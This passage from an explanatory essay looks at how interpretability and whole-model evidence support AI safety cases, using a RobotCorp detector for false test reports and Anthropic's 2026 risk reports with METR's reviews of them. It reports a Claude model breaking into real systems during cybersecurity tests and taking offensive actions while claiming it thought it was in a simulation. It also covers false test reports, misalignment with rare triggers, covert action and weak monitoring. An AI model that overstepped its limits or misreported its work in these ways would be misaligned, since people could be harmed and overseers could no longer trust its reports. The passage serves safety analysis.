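Their example is a medical diagnosis tool that has the same architecture and safety features as one hospitals have used for two years and differs only in its interface. The analogy is weaker for an updated language model, because further training changes the weights, which are what the interpretability evidence describes. Repeating the original analysis with more seeds wouldn't help, since it would only show that the explanation of the old model was stable.

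The Pythia results suggest basing the argument on roles, which lasted through training even as individual heads changed function. RobotCorp could therefore keep the claim that one signal distinguishes true reports from false ones, and have the supplier find that signal again in each new version. The supplier would run the same 300 false reports through the old and new versions and check that the detector still catches them. It should decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the evidence.

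How much work it takes to renew the evidence depends on the claim. A detector takes little work to refit and retest. For an edit, the supplier would have to repeat the search for substitutes, because further training could rebuild the mechanism elsewhere. For an account of nearly everything in the model, the supplier would have to recheck most of the model.

Nanda expects interpretability tools to fail after an update only if the extra training uses a sizable share of the original computing budget, and a developer that spends that much could afford to train new SAEs. RobotCorp couldn't train new SAEs itself without access to the model's activations. Barrett and colleagues note that companies in its position would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers don't currently provide.

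### When a simplification is true enough

Every explanation in coarse units leaves something out, so none would meet a literal standard of truth. Barrett and colleagues use a more practical standard, the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a *felicitous falsehood*. This is a simplification that isn't literally true but is "true enough" for the purpose and makes the structure of the subject easier to see.

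The description "this head copies the recipient's name" is a felicitous falsehood about GPT-2 small's name mover. It is incomplete, but it shows the route by which the name reaches the answer. A felicitous falsehood differs from an assumption, which people accept in order to get on with the reasoning. For example, the assumption "the test prompts resemble real ones" may turn out to be true, but it doesn't reveal anything about the model.

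To decide whether a gap in understanding matters, the person responsible for the decision answers two questions about each item:

1. Do I grasp this?
2. Does my decision depend on grasping it?

If a manager needs only the result of an evaluation, not knowing how it works inside is harmless, and the manager records the gap and moves on. If the decision depends on how the evaluation works, the manager has to learn how it works, give good reasons for trusting someone else's understanding, or not make the decision.

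By this test, the same explanation can be good enough for one use and inadequate for another. Suppose an explanation claims that a single direction represents false test reports, and RobotCorp builds a detector based on that direction. If RobotCorp uses the detector only to choose which tests to rerun first, and eventually reruns them all, a few missed false reports cause delay. If the detector is the only check before the code goes into a robot, a missed false report could injure someone, so RobotCorp has to know when the single-direction explanation fails.

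The second question is hard to answer because a manager can't easily tell whether a decision depends on the 1% of a model that nobody understands. With a detector, people can still count the false reports it misses without knowing why it missed them. A coarse explanation is therefore easiest to defend when someone can measure the effect of what it leaves out. Similarly, the combined score of the two sensors in the earlier example is accurate enough while they agree, and an engineer can make one of them fail to find out what the score leaves out.

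No such measurement is available for the third claim, because the unexplained part may have no effect on any prompt tried so far and still matter on an untested one. A team could hide this problem by limiting the safety case to prompts it can already explain. Barrett and colleagues list this as a warning sign that a case looks coherent only because its authors have narrowed it.

The team has tried its method only on the RobotCorp scenario and on the argument of a book about extinction from AI. It devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands a case but hasn't yet given them to anyone. Someone could also answer the two questions honestly and still be wrong about what the decision depends on.

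### What Anthropic's reports relied on in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports rely mainly on the coarsest unit, the whole model. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released in April, covers Claude Mythos Preview and considers separately whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. The evidence on the first question comes from an alignment audit, use inside the company, checks on the training process, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act covertly. Anthropic mentions a "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models as further reassurance.

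An earlier risk report by Anthropic also used interpretability as supporting evidence, listing "exploratory" interpretability investigations among several reasons to believe that the model couldn't undermine the assessment of its alignment.

The April update also uses a version of the fourth claim. Anthropic had seen no signs of dangerous, coherent goals in heavy use of its earlier models, and it argued that a similar development process would probably produce a similar result. But the new model was a bigger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been, so the company gave this argument less weight. It was also cautious about experiments in which it deliberately tried to train misaligned models, because those used the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

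Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown, severe misalignment across many contexts is "very unlikely", and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is "low". None of the eight main claims in its misalignment argument is that the model contains no harmful mechanism, so the argument doesn't require a complete list of mechanisms. It does require some way of estimating how often the tests would miss a problem. They could miss misalignment that has a rare trigger, for example, and the report lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

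Experiments on the whole model can still test an explanation. In September, Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. The investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and ran the model again, and it still took offensive actions. This resembles patching, but with a change to the input instead of an internal activation. The result is evidence that the stated belief doesn't fully explain the behavior, but it doesn't show which part of the model would have to change.

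Outside reviewers have also worked mostly with large units. In March, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR's public evidence was the report, the model's system card, external research, and METR's own tests, including estimates of the length of software tasks the model can complete. Anthropic also provided some nonpublic evidence.

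METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

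Their doubt about detection concerns coverage. It also means the conclusion may not last, because an argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. A developer would then need better evidence about what the model is inclined to do, and explanations of its internal workings are one possible source.

The review is only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues reached their own conclusions, but based them entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

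### Combining units of different sizes

Each size of unit suits a different claim, so a safety case can use several. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, describes the hope behind this approach, which is that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if other techniques filled the gaps.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of false reports, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but still 10% when they fail on the same reports. A reading vector and an SAE feature fitted to the same activations on the same texts may well share most of their failures, so agreement between a coarse unit and a fine one isn't necessarily independent evidence. Rerunning a sample of the safety tests would be a better second check because it doesn't use the model's activations.

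Units of different sizes can also do different jobs. RobotCorp could apply its coarse detector to all million reports, since reading one direction takes very little compute. In the earlier example, this would flag about 19,400 of them. The supplier could then trace the signals behind a few hundred of the flagged reports, since tracing all million would be far too slow. Suppose the tracing showed that the detector responds mostly to long error logs, which often accompany failed tests. RobotCorp could then test the detector on false reports with short logs, where it would probably do badly. The fine-grained explanation could differ somewhat between seeds and still be useful, because RobotCorp could check its prediction with the new test.

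Extra layers of evidence may make a case look stronger than it is, especially if nobody measures how much their failures overlap. They also can't establish the third claim, since every method might miss the same rare mechanism. RobotCorp would do better to replace that claim with one it can check. If 10,000 of a million reports are false and the detector misses 5% of them, 500 get through. A second check that misses 10% would reduce this to 50 if its failures were unrelated to the detector's, but in the worst case all 500 would still get through. RobotCorp can find out which figure is closer by rerunning the tests for a random sample of reports that both checks passed, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable in a robot that works next to people.
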